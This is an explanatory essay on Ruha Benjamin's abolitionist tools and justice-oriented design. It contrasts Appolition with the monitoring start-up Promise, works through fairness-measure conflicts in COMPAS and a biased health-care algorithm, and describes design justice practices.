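# Ruha Benjamin's abolitionist tools and her program for justice-oriented technology design

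## What an abolitionist tool is and how to tell one from a reform

Ruha Benjamin is a sociologist at Princeton University who studies how racism and technology shape each other. Her best-known book, *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code* (2019), is about technologies that reproduce racial inequality while their makers promote them as fairer or more objective than the discriminatory systems of the past. She calls this the New Jim Code, after *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book about mass imprisonment, whose title refers to the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. The abolitionist tools are the constructive part of Benjamin's argument. She takes the word "abolitionist" from the movement to abolish prisons, and she wants people who design automated systems, or live under them, to judge reforms the way that movement does.

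Background checks on job applicants show how the New Jim Code works. The firms that sell them reportedly consider only facts such as arrests and convictions, not race. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, the fifth chapter of the book, Benjamin cites a National Employment Law Project report, according to which such checks shut 65 million people out of jobs. The burden falls more heavily on Black Americans, who were imprisoned at about five times the rate of white Americans in 2022, according to government figures quoted by the legal scholar Daniel Fryer in *Reforming Abolition*. This disparity can arise without anyone intending it. Benjamin's examples of the New Jim Code range from systems that openly rank people to well-meant attempts to remove bias that instead add to it.

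### Prison abolition

Prison abolition is the movement to end reliance on prisons and policing and to build the services and institutions that would make them unnecessary. Critical Resistance, founded in 1997, is one of its central American organizations. The group's leaflet *What is Abolition?* traces the name to the campaigners against slavery, who believed slavery was beyond repair. Critical Resistance holds the same view of prisons, and its stated goal is to "shrink the system into non-existence."

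Abolition involves building things as well as ending them. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, one of the movement's leading theorists, told Petitjean (2018), in *Prisons and Class Warfare*, that people who picture abolition as overnight erasure overlook the work of making something. She takes this from W. E. B. Du Bois's history of the years after the Civil War, when slavery had ended but what freed people would have next was still undecided. Benjamin makes the same point by citing a remark by Marbre Stahly-Butts, executive director of Law for Black Lives, that rich places such as the Hamptons are already "abolitionist" because families there also have drug problems and sexual assault but deal with them without police on every block.

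Benjamin wants money moved from prisons to schools and public housing, but she follows Critical Resistance in warning that many schools and housing projects already police the people they serve, and that more money would make them better at policing them. Gilmore's interview with Petitjean includes the example of a project in Los Angeles public housing that offers residents health services and tutoring for their children only if they cooperate with the police.

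Abolitionists want to end what they call the prison–industrial complex. Critical Resistance defines this as the overlapping interests of government and industry that use surveillance, policing and imprisonment as answers to economic, social and political problems. Benjamin reports a dispute over the phrase's accuracy. Some people prefer "corrections industrial complex," because probation and surveillance are the fastest-growing part of the system. Others question both "industrial" and "complex" because corrections budgets come to less than 1 percent of GDP, private firms employ less than 0.5 percent of prisoners, and counties and states run the system piecemeal, with no central body like the Pentagon.

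Gilmore would accept much of this. She calls private prisons an "infinitesimal" part of mass incarceration, and Jacobin's *The Prison-Industrial Complex Goes Beyond Cops and Jails* (2022), an article on her work, notes that most of the money comes from public treasuries. Benjamin keeps the term as a rhetorical device and broadens "profit" to include political power, property and even television ratings. The doubters seem to be right about the numbers, but the dispute matters less for judging a tool. A county jail and a county contract for tracking software are both public spending, so keeping private companies out would not by itself make a system less carceral (less bound up with imprisonment, policing and the monitoring of people under court or state supervision).

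### The non-reformist reform

Prison abolitionists still have to decide which partial changes are worth having in the meantime. They borrowed a test from André Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist who wrote about "non-reformist reforms" in 1964. According to *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021), Gorz was arguing with two camps. Social democrats thought elections and parliamentary deals could tame capitalism. Communists were waiting for it to collapse, and some feared that any real gain for workers would make it bearable. Gorz wanted gains that would leave workers stronger for future struggles.

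Gorz defines a non-reformist reform as one that starts from what people need, whether or not the existing system can accommodate it. Engler and Engler draw three more criteria from his writing: the reform is a step toward something larger, people win it through their own struggle, and it shifts power toward them once it is in place. By the second criterion, a raise won through a strike differs from the same raise handed down by an employer. The wording of a demand does not settle whether it is a non-reformist reform. Gorz gave the example of a program to build 500,000 homes, which could be "neo-capitalist or anti-capitalist" depending on what happened to the landowners and who did the building.

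Gilmore describes imprisoned people making the same judgment, though she doesn't use Gorz's phrase. California was planning "gender responsive" prisons in which, for example, mothers could live with their children. About 3,000 people held in the state's women's prisons organized against the plan, at some personal risk. They argued that the new buildings would let the state lock up more people and would not improve their lives.

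Gorz left his standard loose, and groups that adopt it tend to turn it into lists of questions, as Waging Nonviolence (2021) observed. Critical Resistance has a chart with four, which In These Times' *Beware of Police "Reforms" That Reinforce the Very System Killing Us* presents to its readers. Shehk, Weiss and colleagues (2021) use a spectrum from reformist to abolitionist, with New Jersey and Atlanta among their case studies. A fuller test comes from Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, whose first author is the lawyer Benjamin quotes on the Hamptons. For them a radical reform has to do five things:

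- shrink the system doing the harm
- rely on ways of organizing life that contradict the prevailing ones
- shift power to the people directly affected
- acknowledge and repair past harm
- improve those people's material conditions, or at least not worsen them

Fryer thinks the distinction is too blurry to be useful. Ending cash bail looks non-reformist because it attacks detention before trial, but it also looks reformist because it makes the remaining imprisonment seem more legitimate. Akbar concedes much of this in an example Fryer quotes, in which one group may back a 5 percent cut in a police budget as a step toward abolition while its coalition partner hopes the same cut will restore the police to their proper role. This ambiguity makes it hard to sort reforms by their ultimate meaning. It matters less for narrower questions that evidence can answer, such as whether a particular device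 sends people back to jail.

### What counts as an abolitionist tool

Benjamin defines abolitionist tools broadly, as forms of resistance to the New Jim Code that "retool solidarity and rethink justice." An app, a set of statistics, or a joke can be one. Her historical examples are Ida B. Wells-Barnett's *The Red Record* (1895), which used figures to show how widespread lynching was, and Du Bois's charts and maps of Black life.

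In 2017, three developers made a satirical crime map for *The New Inquiry* magazine. It imitates police forecasting software, which usually marks neighborhoods where it predicts street crime, but it marks city blocks where financial crime is likely. An app warns users as they walk into one of these blocks. The developers were also working on a face recognition program to pick out likely offenders, using the LinkedIn photographs of 7,000 corporate executives. The average face was white and male. Every feature copies something that people have seriously proposed or built for use on poorer suspects. Benjamin says it remains to be seen whether such work can change how a society treats crime.

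Her reason for counting stories as tools is partly empirical. She cites a Stanford team that showed people statistics on racial disparities in policing and imprisonment, and found that the figures made them more punitive and less willing to support policies that might help. Accurate data had done harm because the audience already had a story to fit it into. (This is also a caution for anyone who expects that measuring a bias will be enough to end it.)

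These different things have solidarity in common, which Benjamin distinguishes from access and charity. Access lets people use something that others designed. Charity helps the less fortunate without questioning who distributes fortune. Solidarity starts from the idea that the people involved share a fate. Benjamin's example is a young mother on welfare who told the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in 2000 that caseworkers were tracking her spending through her benefits card. She told Eubanks "You're next" and advised her to pay attention.

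This definition is wide enough for readers to interpret it in many ways. *Towards an Abolitionist AI* (Earl, 2021), a paper by a computing specialist, takes from Benjamin a list that includes audits, fair treatment of data workers and software that intercepts racist abuse. But a filter for abusive messages may not shrink anything carceral. A complete catalogue is also impossible, since Benjamin thinks some tools should stay secret. She recalls that Frederick Douglass rebuked supposed allies for publicizing the routes people used to escape slavery.

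### Appolition and Promise

Four recurring questions in Benjamin's chapter can serve as a test for telling an abolitionist tool from a reform. The list is a reconstruction, since she gives no checklist. Does the tool shrink the carceral system or extend it? Who pays for it, and who profits? Who controls it? What happens to a person who breaks a rule?

Benjamin applies the second question to virtual reality job training for prisoners, which at first looks like an abolitionist tool. After release, trainees will still face employers who screen out people with convictions. So she asks who profits from the training and whether it quiets demands to change hiring.

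Her main example is a pair of products aimed at the injustice of cash bail. Under cash bail, a court releases a defendant before trial in exchange for a deposit, and people who cannot raise the money wait in jail. Appolition, which the developers Kortney Ziegler and Tiffany Mikell launched in November 2017, collected small donations toward these deposits. According to Vice, a user linked a bank account, and the app rounded each card purchase up to the nearest dollar and donated the difference. About 85 percent of the money reached the National Bail Out collective, a network of Black organizers who post bail and campaign to end it, and the rest covered overhead.

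Appolition mostly does well on the four questions. Donors pay, and organizers who want to abolish cash bail decide how to spend the money. The person released wears no tracker. When an audience member asked whether the app was giving jails more money, Ziegler answered that the court returns the deposit once a case is over, so the same dollars can free someone else. Still, the app pays whatever bail the system sets, and a released defendant who misses a court date faces the same consequences as anyone else on bail. In NewsOne's *Bail App Creator Kortney Ziegler Helps End Incarceration Injustices*, Ziegler called the contribution "a tiny dent in the system."

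It is hard to say exactly how small Appolition was. Benjamin reports 8,000 enrollments and $230,000 raised for local organizations, whose bail payments freed over 65 people. But Vice, which she cites for the amount raised and the number freed, reported only $60,000 in February 2018. In Data & Society's *Race After Technology*, a recording of a talk she gave after finishing the book, Benjamin used lower numbers, $137,000 and at least 40 people. Vice also corrected its story, which had first said that Appolition's money bailed out 23 people, to explain that the money was part of a larger effort. Similarly, the local groups freed the 65 people in Benjamin's count, with Appolition as one source of funds.

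Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z, also offered a way out of jail for people who could not afford bail. It raised $3 million from investors and sold counties an app and GPS monitoring to track defendants after release. Jay-Z and others called it a "decarceration start-up." Benjamin considers it a model case of the New Jim Code, and a dangerous one because it is presented as social betterment. Investors profit from the sales, and the company works with law enforcement. A defendant can go back to jail for a technical violation, such as a missed check-in, which breaks the rules of supervision but need not be a crime. BYP100, a Black activist organization, warned that companies like this would extend the prison–industrial complex into the digital world.

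The prices explain much of the worry. By Benjamin's figures, a county can spend up to $200 a day to hold someone in jail, while Promise can charge $17 to monitor them. Suppose a county monitors twelve people, only one of whom would otherwise have been in jail. It spends $204 a day and saves $200, so it roughly breaks even, and eleven people who would have gone home free now carry a tracker. If two of the twelve are then jailed for technical violations, and stay about as long as the one would have, the jail is fuller than before. If jail costs only $100 a day, the county breaks even when about one in six of the people it monitors would otherwise have been in jail. This example is hypothetical, but at these prices a tight budget would not stop monitoring from spreading well beyond the people it was supposed to release.

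### Whether a monitor is better than a cell

Someone in jail because they can't pay bail might find all this beside the point, since a tracker would let them go home tonight. Harawa (2024) raises the general objection in *In the Shadows of Suffering* by asking how a reform can be bad if it helps even one person suffer a little less. The law professor Rachel Barkow argues more sharply that abolitionists who oppose incremental reforms sacrifice people who are in trouble now to a utopia that will never arrive. Defector summarizes her argument to rebut it. One case that supports her charge is Proposition 47, which Fryer mentions. This California measure turned certain felonies into misdemeanors, including for people already serving time. In its first three years, almost 4,700 of them got new sentences and went free. Gilmore opposed the measure because it reinforced the idea that some people deserve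 prison.

Benjamin concedes that constant surveillance is "arguably better than jail" and that not being in a cage is an improvement. But she replies that a "digital cell" is still a form of social control, and that a company serious about decarceration would have to shrink the system. The women prisoners in California are good evidence that refusing a reform need not mean sacrificing other people, since they turned down a nicer prison on their own behalf. But a defendant who turns down a monitor may be choosing jail, and Benjamin quotes nobody who had to make that choice.

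The objection is therefore strong if counties use trackers on people they would otherwise jail, but if they use them on people they would otherwise release, Promise adds suffering without relieving any. Benjamin doesn't say how many people are in either group. Her evidence is circumstantial. The prison companies GEO Group and CoreCivic have been moving into ankle monitors and other digital tracking. The industry therefore probably expects monitoring to grow, but that growth could come from emptying jails or from reaching new people. Critical Resistance (2021) rejects monitoring outright, arguing that it turns the home into a place of incarceration and brings everyone in the household into more frequent contact with the system. These harms are plausible and would matter even where monitoring does replace jail, but they don't show how often it does.

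The closest evidence to a measured pattern comes from prisons. Gilmore says that whenever California built a prison to ease crowding, the number of prisoners rose by more than the new prison could hold. If capacity fills up like that, monitoring might fill up faster, because it is cheap and needs no construction. But this is a stretch, since Gilmore is reporting what her own campaign argued, and the state may have been building because it already expected more prisoners. A better test would track the number of people in jail and on monitors before and after a county signs a contract, and compare both with similar counties that did not sign. Until someone does that for a product like Promise, Benjamin's claim that it extends the system is only a reasonable inference from incentives.

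Promise has largely left the business Benjamin criticized. *Promise Co-Founder and CEO Phaedra Ellis-Lamkins on Being a Force for Good* (Amos, 2021), a March 2021 profile written for the company's investor Y Combinator, reports that Promise had just raised $20 million to help people pay what they owe to governments, such as utility bills, child support and parking tickets. Ellis-Lamkins told Amos that the company had to work with treasurers and mayors "instead of people who are inclined to incarcerate people." Her statement is close to Benjamin's complaint about who controlled the product, though nothing suggests that Benjamin's criticism caused the change.

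Awal (2019), in *Meet the brain behind the mobile app that converts spare change*, still wrote about Appolition in the present tense in October 2019. How long the app ran after that is uncertain.

The newer Promise does better on the four questions, though not perfectly. It offers interest-free installment plans, and Ellis-Lamkins told Government Technology, in *Payment Tech Startup Promise Tackles Utility Billing*, that more than 20,000 customers of the Louisville water company had received help keeping their water on. Promise still sells to governments and earns part of its income by hitting repayment targets. Jay-Z is no longer closely involved, but the company still works in criminal justice, where its software now handles repayments.

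## Correcting a biased algorithm or rejecting its use: the difference from technical fairness research

Promise sold counties a way to track people. Many other products give courts, hospitals and lenders a risk score, a number that a model produces to predict an outcome such as rearrest or illness. These institutions use the score to decide how to treat a person. If a score disadvantages Black people, its makers can try to correct it, or the institution can stop using it. Technical fairness research is mostly about correction. Benjamin doesn't oppose every correction, but she thinks the work often starts too late, after someone has decided what to predict and what to do with the prediction.

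Fairness researchers choose a mathematical measure of bias and test the model against it for each group. If the model fails, they change the data it learns from, the target it predicts, or the threshold above which a score counts as high.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Take a score that sorts defendants into high and low risk of reoffending. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group:

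- the base rate (p): the share of the group that reoffends, according to the records
- the false positive rate (FPR): among people who do not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label
- the false negative rate (FNR): among people who do reoffend, the share with a low-risk label
- the positive predictive value (PPV): among people with a high-risk label, the share who go on to reoffend

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties them together:

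$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, and p × (1 − FNR) of the group are correctly labeled high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labeled high-risk by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

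Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

In both groups, 60 percent of people labeled high-risk reoffend, so the label is equally reliable. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in Group A are four times as likely to get the label as those in Group B. As long as the groups' base rates differ, a score cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups unless it makes no mistakes.

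This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analyzed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so equal reliability had to produce unequal error rates.

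She then looked at what a designer could give up. Keeping the PPV equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the level for white defendants would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Letting the PPV differ somewhat makes it much easier to balance the error rates, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. She thinks this may be the better choice in at least some cases.

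### What the equation takes for granted

The equation treats each base rate as a fact about the group, whereas Benjamin would first ask why the recorded rates differ. Records of reoffending depend on whom the police catch. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes.

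Suppose 500 people in each of the two groups above reoffend, but police catch all 500 in Group A and only 200 in Group B. The recorded base rates are still 50 and 20 percent, and the false positive rates are still 40 and 10 percent, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. This is an extreme case, and nobody knows how much of the gap in Broward County arose this way. But a researcher with only the arrest records could not distinguish this case from one in which the groups reoffended at different rates.

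The effect of these errors also depends on how the score is used. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, people in Group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.6 months more than their counterparts in Group B (12 months times the 30-point gap in false positive rates). If the label leads to a place in a treatment program, the same errors benefit Group A. The use of COMPAS has changed over time. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help plan and manage cases in the corrections system, rather than for sentencing.

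Equalizing error rates also leaves open whether the decision should be automated at all. A court could equalize the rates in the example by giving 320 of Group B's 800 non-reoffenders a high-risk label, instead of 80. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent. The score would pass ProPublica's test, but 240 more people who would not have reoffended would face detention. No one recommends this, but it shows that equality between groups does not limit how many people a court locks up, which is a prison abolitionist's main concern.

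### The health-care algorithm

The best-known correction of a biased score comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers usually see only such a tool's outputs, but this team also had its inputs and knew its target.

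"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It compared each patient's algorithmic risk score with their medical records and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a program that provided extra care to people with complex health needs, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th.

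At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, was biased because it was designed to predict how much a patient would cost the following year.

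The algorithm predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, so a fairness test based on cost would have found little wrong. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of fixing this in several ways, and the results differ a lot. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but this figure describes an ideal algorithm. The team also trained real models that differed only in their targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the target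 was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting spending, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on cost.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to build on this in a future version, so the reduction is a test result, not a measured improvement in care. The team also offered other organizations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

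Doctors' judgment had done little to fix the problem. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

### Benjamin's commentary in Science

Benjamin's commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, appeared in the same issue of *Science*. She praised the researchers for identifying the precise mechanism behind the bias, which most analysts cannot do without access to proprietary algorithms. She also credited them with building a finer measure of health than the developers had used.

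Benjamin imagined a hospital using a cost-based risk tool to assess Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with pain and bleeding. Because hospitals have spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates how much care Lacks needs. Staff send her home, and she dies of cancer. The real Lacks was treated in a segregated ward and also died. Benjamin argues that the segregated hospital produces the data that the apparently neutral tool learns from.

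Benjamin objected mainly to how the study explained the cost gap. The study attributed part of the gap to "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system, and mentioned reduced trust. Benjamin replied that Black patients do not cost less so much as they are "valued less," and that the real problem is medicine's lack of trustworthiness. Her criticism is a little harsh, since the study also discusses discrimination and cites a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors, and she acknowledges that it mentions some of this context. Part of the disagreement is therefore about wording, though she thinks wording determines whom people hold responsible.

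Changing the target alters who gets into the program, but it doesn't change why hospitals spend less on Black patients. It also adds no places, so in the simulation each Black patient who gets in displaces a white patient. The new target may still miss some illness, because it relies partly on diagnoses and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker.

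Benjamin wanted tools that evaluate "the production of risk by institutions" instead of the risk of individuals. She did not say how such a tool would work, but measuring the $1,801 gap is close to an example. A regulator who calculated the same gap for every hospital would learn where Black patients were getting less care for the same illnesses, and could demand an explanation from those hospitals.

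### Care and punishment

None of this justifies keeping the cost-based score. Correcting it would get nurses and appointments to sicker patients sooner, and a false positive would only give someone attention they didn't need, though it might use up a scarce place. The correction also doesn't expand any carceral system. Someone who agrees with Benjamin about the causes of the gap can still want the new target adopted immediately.

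Courts are a harder case than hospitals. Hospitals can check a cost prediction against blood tests and diagnoses, but courts have no comparable record of the crimes that police never solved. A false positive in court can also put someone in jail.

In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) makes the abolitionist case against pretrial risk scores. He cites a 2018 statement in which more than 100 civil rights and community groups argued that arrest data mainly document what police and prosecutors do. He also argues that violent crime before trial is so rare that an accurate model would predict almost no defendant will commit it. The scores look informative because they also count minor offenses, for which police make more arrests in heavily policed neighborhoods. Movva would rather have data scientists study the powerful. His example is a model that Chelsea Barabas and colleagues built as a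 thought experiment to predict which judges will set unaffordable bail without due process.

The usual reply is that judges are biased too. Chouldechova points to a large literature in which data-driven tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, and warns against abandoning them because of "negative headlines." Movva himself reports an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that algorithmic decisions could jail fewer people with no increase in crime. If that is right, refusing a score could keep people in jail who would otherwise go home. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. It also assumes that judges would follow the algorithm, but Movva notes that judges in Kentucky often used their scores inconsistently or not at all.

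Randomized trials can help with this last problem. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on one in Utah, where judges making the first decision about bail saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to simulate how judges' habits can distort the measured effect of a score. Such trials compare judges' decisions with and without a score. An abolitionist would want a third group of defendants, whom the court simply releases and helps get to their hearings.

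Criticism of arrest data can also support correcting an algorithm rather than rejecting it. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that accuracy at predicting rearrest is the wrong measure if rearrest is itself biased. This answers a common objection to fairness adjustments, that they make predictions less accurate and so endanger the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Black defendants in the COMPAS data received scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. When they trained a standard model on those data, Black defendants' likelihood of being in the high-risk category rose from 2.07 to 2.66 times that of white defendants.

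When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai forced the model to label equal shares of each group as high risk, its measured accuracy for Black defendants fell by about 31 percent. They argue that much of this loss does no real harm to society. Their argument is sound but limited, and their error counts are hard to interpret. Among Black defendants, false negatives fell from 63 to 2 while false positives rose from 107 to 250. The article defines false positives as people wrongly labeled high risk, so the adjusted model would put more harmless people at risk of jail. But its discussion suggests the reverse, that the model almost never labels such people high risk. Under either reading, the records are too biased to show how many of the 250 errors were real.

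The case for rejecting a score is much stronger in a courtroom than in a hospital, but it depends on what would replace the score. Going back to cash bail and unaided judges could easily be worse for defendants.

### Criticism from within the field

Some fairness researchers share part of Benjamin's dissatisfaction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the habit of judging fairness by comparing a single number with a fixed cutoff. In small groups, such as older Black women in a modest data set, chance alone can produce an apparent bias or hide a real one. A model can also favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so the biases cancel out and the totals look fair. Ferrara also objects to treating people as isolated data points when networks and rankings shape their opportunities.

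His remedies are still mostly technical, including better statistical tests and models that abstain when they are uncertain. Abstaining is a useful safeguard, but the institution keeps using the model for everyone else.

Green (2021), introducing the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues that technology ethics, in which he includes algorithmic fairness, focuses too narrowly on engineers and design, and that companies can adopt its language without changing much of what they do. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, finds that algorithmic fairness research is largely disconnected from scholarship on racism, even though racial bias motivated much of the work on fairness. One pattern she describes is "naturalization," or presenting a racial inequality as simply the way things are. An example would be treating a difference in arrest rates as a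 fixed property of two groups.

But Watson-Daniels also says that the central ideas of *Race After Technology* are hard to turn into concrete scientific questions, partly because the book covers so many technologies. This seems right. A researcher can test whether a new target reduces the gap in chronic conditions, but it is less clear what result would show that a hospital had begun to value Black patients equally. Researchers could start by measuring the gap in spending.

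### The May 2026 exchange

Benjamin returned to the subject on May 12, 2026, in a public conversation with Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, vice president of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, at a conference in Washington, D.C. According to the transcript in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026), Benjamin warned against a long-term strategy of making one tool after another "a little less harmful, a little more fair." She compared this to releasing drugs into the population, seeing what harm they do, and then adjusting them. She added that she did not want to minimize fights over particular tools.

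Montoya-Boyer offered a counterexample. Home appraisers have long undervalued houses in Black communities, and she said, without giving figures, that some AI-driven appraisal tools are now less biased. Benjamin did not dispute this. She responded by describing a different kind of tool, which housing advocates can use to identify landlords who break the law.

The appraisal example supports Montoya-Boyer's side, if the evidence holds up. Homeowners need valuations to sell or borrow, and hardly anyone wants to abolish them, so a less biased appraisal helps a Black family immediately. A tool for exposing bad landlords would not give that family a fairer valuation, though it could protect tenants whom a fairer appraisal would not help.

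Benjamin's comparison with drugs also brings her closer to fairness researchers than she may have intended. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, based on measured benefits and harms. A similar system for risk scores would need agreed measures of error for each group before a product went on sale, and technical fairness research tries to supply those measures. The system would also need someone with the authority to refuse approval.

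## Designing and building technology with the people affected

Benjamin also wants to change how people decide whether to build a product, which happens before a regulator can refuse it. She starts with design thinking, a method that businesses, universities and public agencies use to develop products and services. The most common version has five steps, in which designers empathize with the people who will use the product, define a problem, ideate (think up possible solutions), build a prototype and test it.

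Promoters of the method call it human-centered. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, Benjamin argues that the human in question is probably whoever pays the designer. For example, a designer at Promise could have interviewed defendants sympathetically, learned that night shifts made them miss check-ins, and built better reminders. But Promise's customers were counties, so the interviews were unlikely to lead it to tell a county that these defendants needed no tracker.

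Benjamin also distrusts the first step, empathy. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg toured hurricane-damaged Puerto Rico as a cartoon avatar in Facebook's virtual reality app. He later apologized to anyone he had offended and said empathy was one of the technology's most powerful features. Some evidence suggests that imagining other people's lives works badly as a design method. *Design Practices* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) cites a meta-analysis that discredited disability simulation, in which people without disabilities use a wheelchair for a while to learn what disability is like. Participants lack the skills that wheelchair users develop, so they overestimate what disabled people have lost. They also tend to think of devices for the person's body when wheelchair users might prefer changes to the building.

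### Design justice

Sasha Costanza-Chock, who taught at MIT, developed design justice with the Design Justice Network, a group of designers and organizers connected to the Allied Media Conference in Detroit. Its practitioners examine how design distributes benefits and burdens among groups of people, and they call for those who usually bear the burdens to lead the work.

*Design Justice*, the 2020 book that includes *Design Practices*, opens with an airport body scanner. The operator presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female, and the software compares the traveler's body with a statistical norm. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, sets off an alert whichever button the operator presses, and a body search follows. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the two categories are built into the buttons, the data and the rule about which officer does the search.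 Adding a third button would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

The Design Justice Network has ten principles, last updated in 2018. In them, the network puts a design's effect on a community ahead of the designer's intentions, treats the designer as a facilitator instead of an expert, and calls for results that the community controls. To judge a project, the network asks who participated, who benefited and who was harmed.

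In February 2019 the network and the Data Justice Lab held a workshop that applied these questions to a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a high-tech district in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs later dropped the plan, though the workshop played at most a small part in that decision. AIGA Eye on Design credits Block Sidewalk, a campaign against the project, while the company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

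Costanza-Chock also asks who owns the result. From the 1960s, Scandinavian trade unions and software developers worked together on what they called participatory design. In one project, UTOPIA, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union helped create page-layout software with newspaper typographers. Some companies have since reduced the method to workshops that collect people's ideas, which the companies turn into products and sell back to them. Most people who attend a design workshop have nothing comparable to the typographers' union, which could bargain over new machines. This is probably why *Design Practices* describes design justice at its best as a form of community organizing.

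### Steps for a project team

Costanza-Chock says the book is not a manual, but its advice and the network's principles suggest roughly this procedure:

1. Start with an organization that the affected people already lead, and ask what it is working on.
2. Find out what already works, and decide whether to build anything.
3. Sign an agreement on roles, pay, decisions and ownership before design begins.
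4. Give people with direct experience of the problem real decisions at every stage, including the definition of the problem.
5. Work out how someone hostile could use the product or its data.
6. Set aside money for upkeep, and agree on who can shut the product down.
7. After release, check who benefited and who was harmed.

The second step can end the project. Costanza-Chock was the lead co-author of #MoreThanCode, a study based on interviews with 109 people who use technology for social causes and on focus groups with 79 participants. It concluded that the most pressing problems usually don't require new technology. One interviewee described an iPad self-assessment for elderly people that "completely failed" and a brochure that did much better. *Design Justice* also says that designers should refuse to work on systems that nobody should build in any form, instead of making them more inclusive.

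Skipping the fifth step can be dangerous even when everyone means well. Another interviewee had helped build a text-message system for registering voters. The team then added a way to vote by text, mostly because it was technically possible. Text messages are unencrypted, so anyone who obtained the phone companies' records could have seen how people voted.

*Design Practices* offers a chart for the fourth step. The stages of a project run along the bottom, and the height of a line shows how much control the community has at each stage. If a company asked residents for ideas and later had them test a prototype, the line would have two bumps, with a dip between them where the company chose what to build. Consultation of this kind can be worse than useless. One interviewee criticized civic planning platforms that collected residents' opinions but could not act on them.

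Costanza-Chock concedes that an inclusive design process can produce something useless, and that people may love something made without them. Designers also have to choose the scale at which to address a problem. In one of the book's examples, an upstream petrochemical plant pollutes a fishing community's water. A design team could make filters, which remove only some of the pollution, or help force the plant to stop. This resembles the choice between correcting a biased score and rejecting it. In this case, it seems clear that the team should do both if it can, because people need drinking water in the meantime and filters don't make the plant more powerful, though they might make closing it seem less urgent.

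### Whether all social change is design

Benjamin likes the aims of design justice but is uneasy about the word "design." Participants at a workshop on "subversive design" said that design meant, among other things, solving problems, creating space and keeping power. She suggested that design is "a colonizing project," because people now use the word for everything. She worries that when people demand liberatory designs instead of liberation, their demand sounds more acceptable but they are asking for less.

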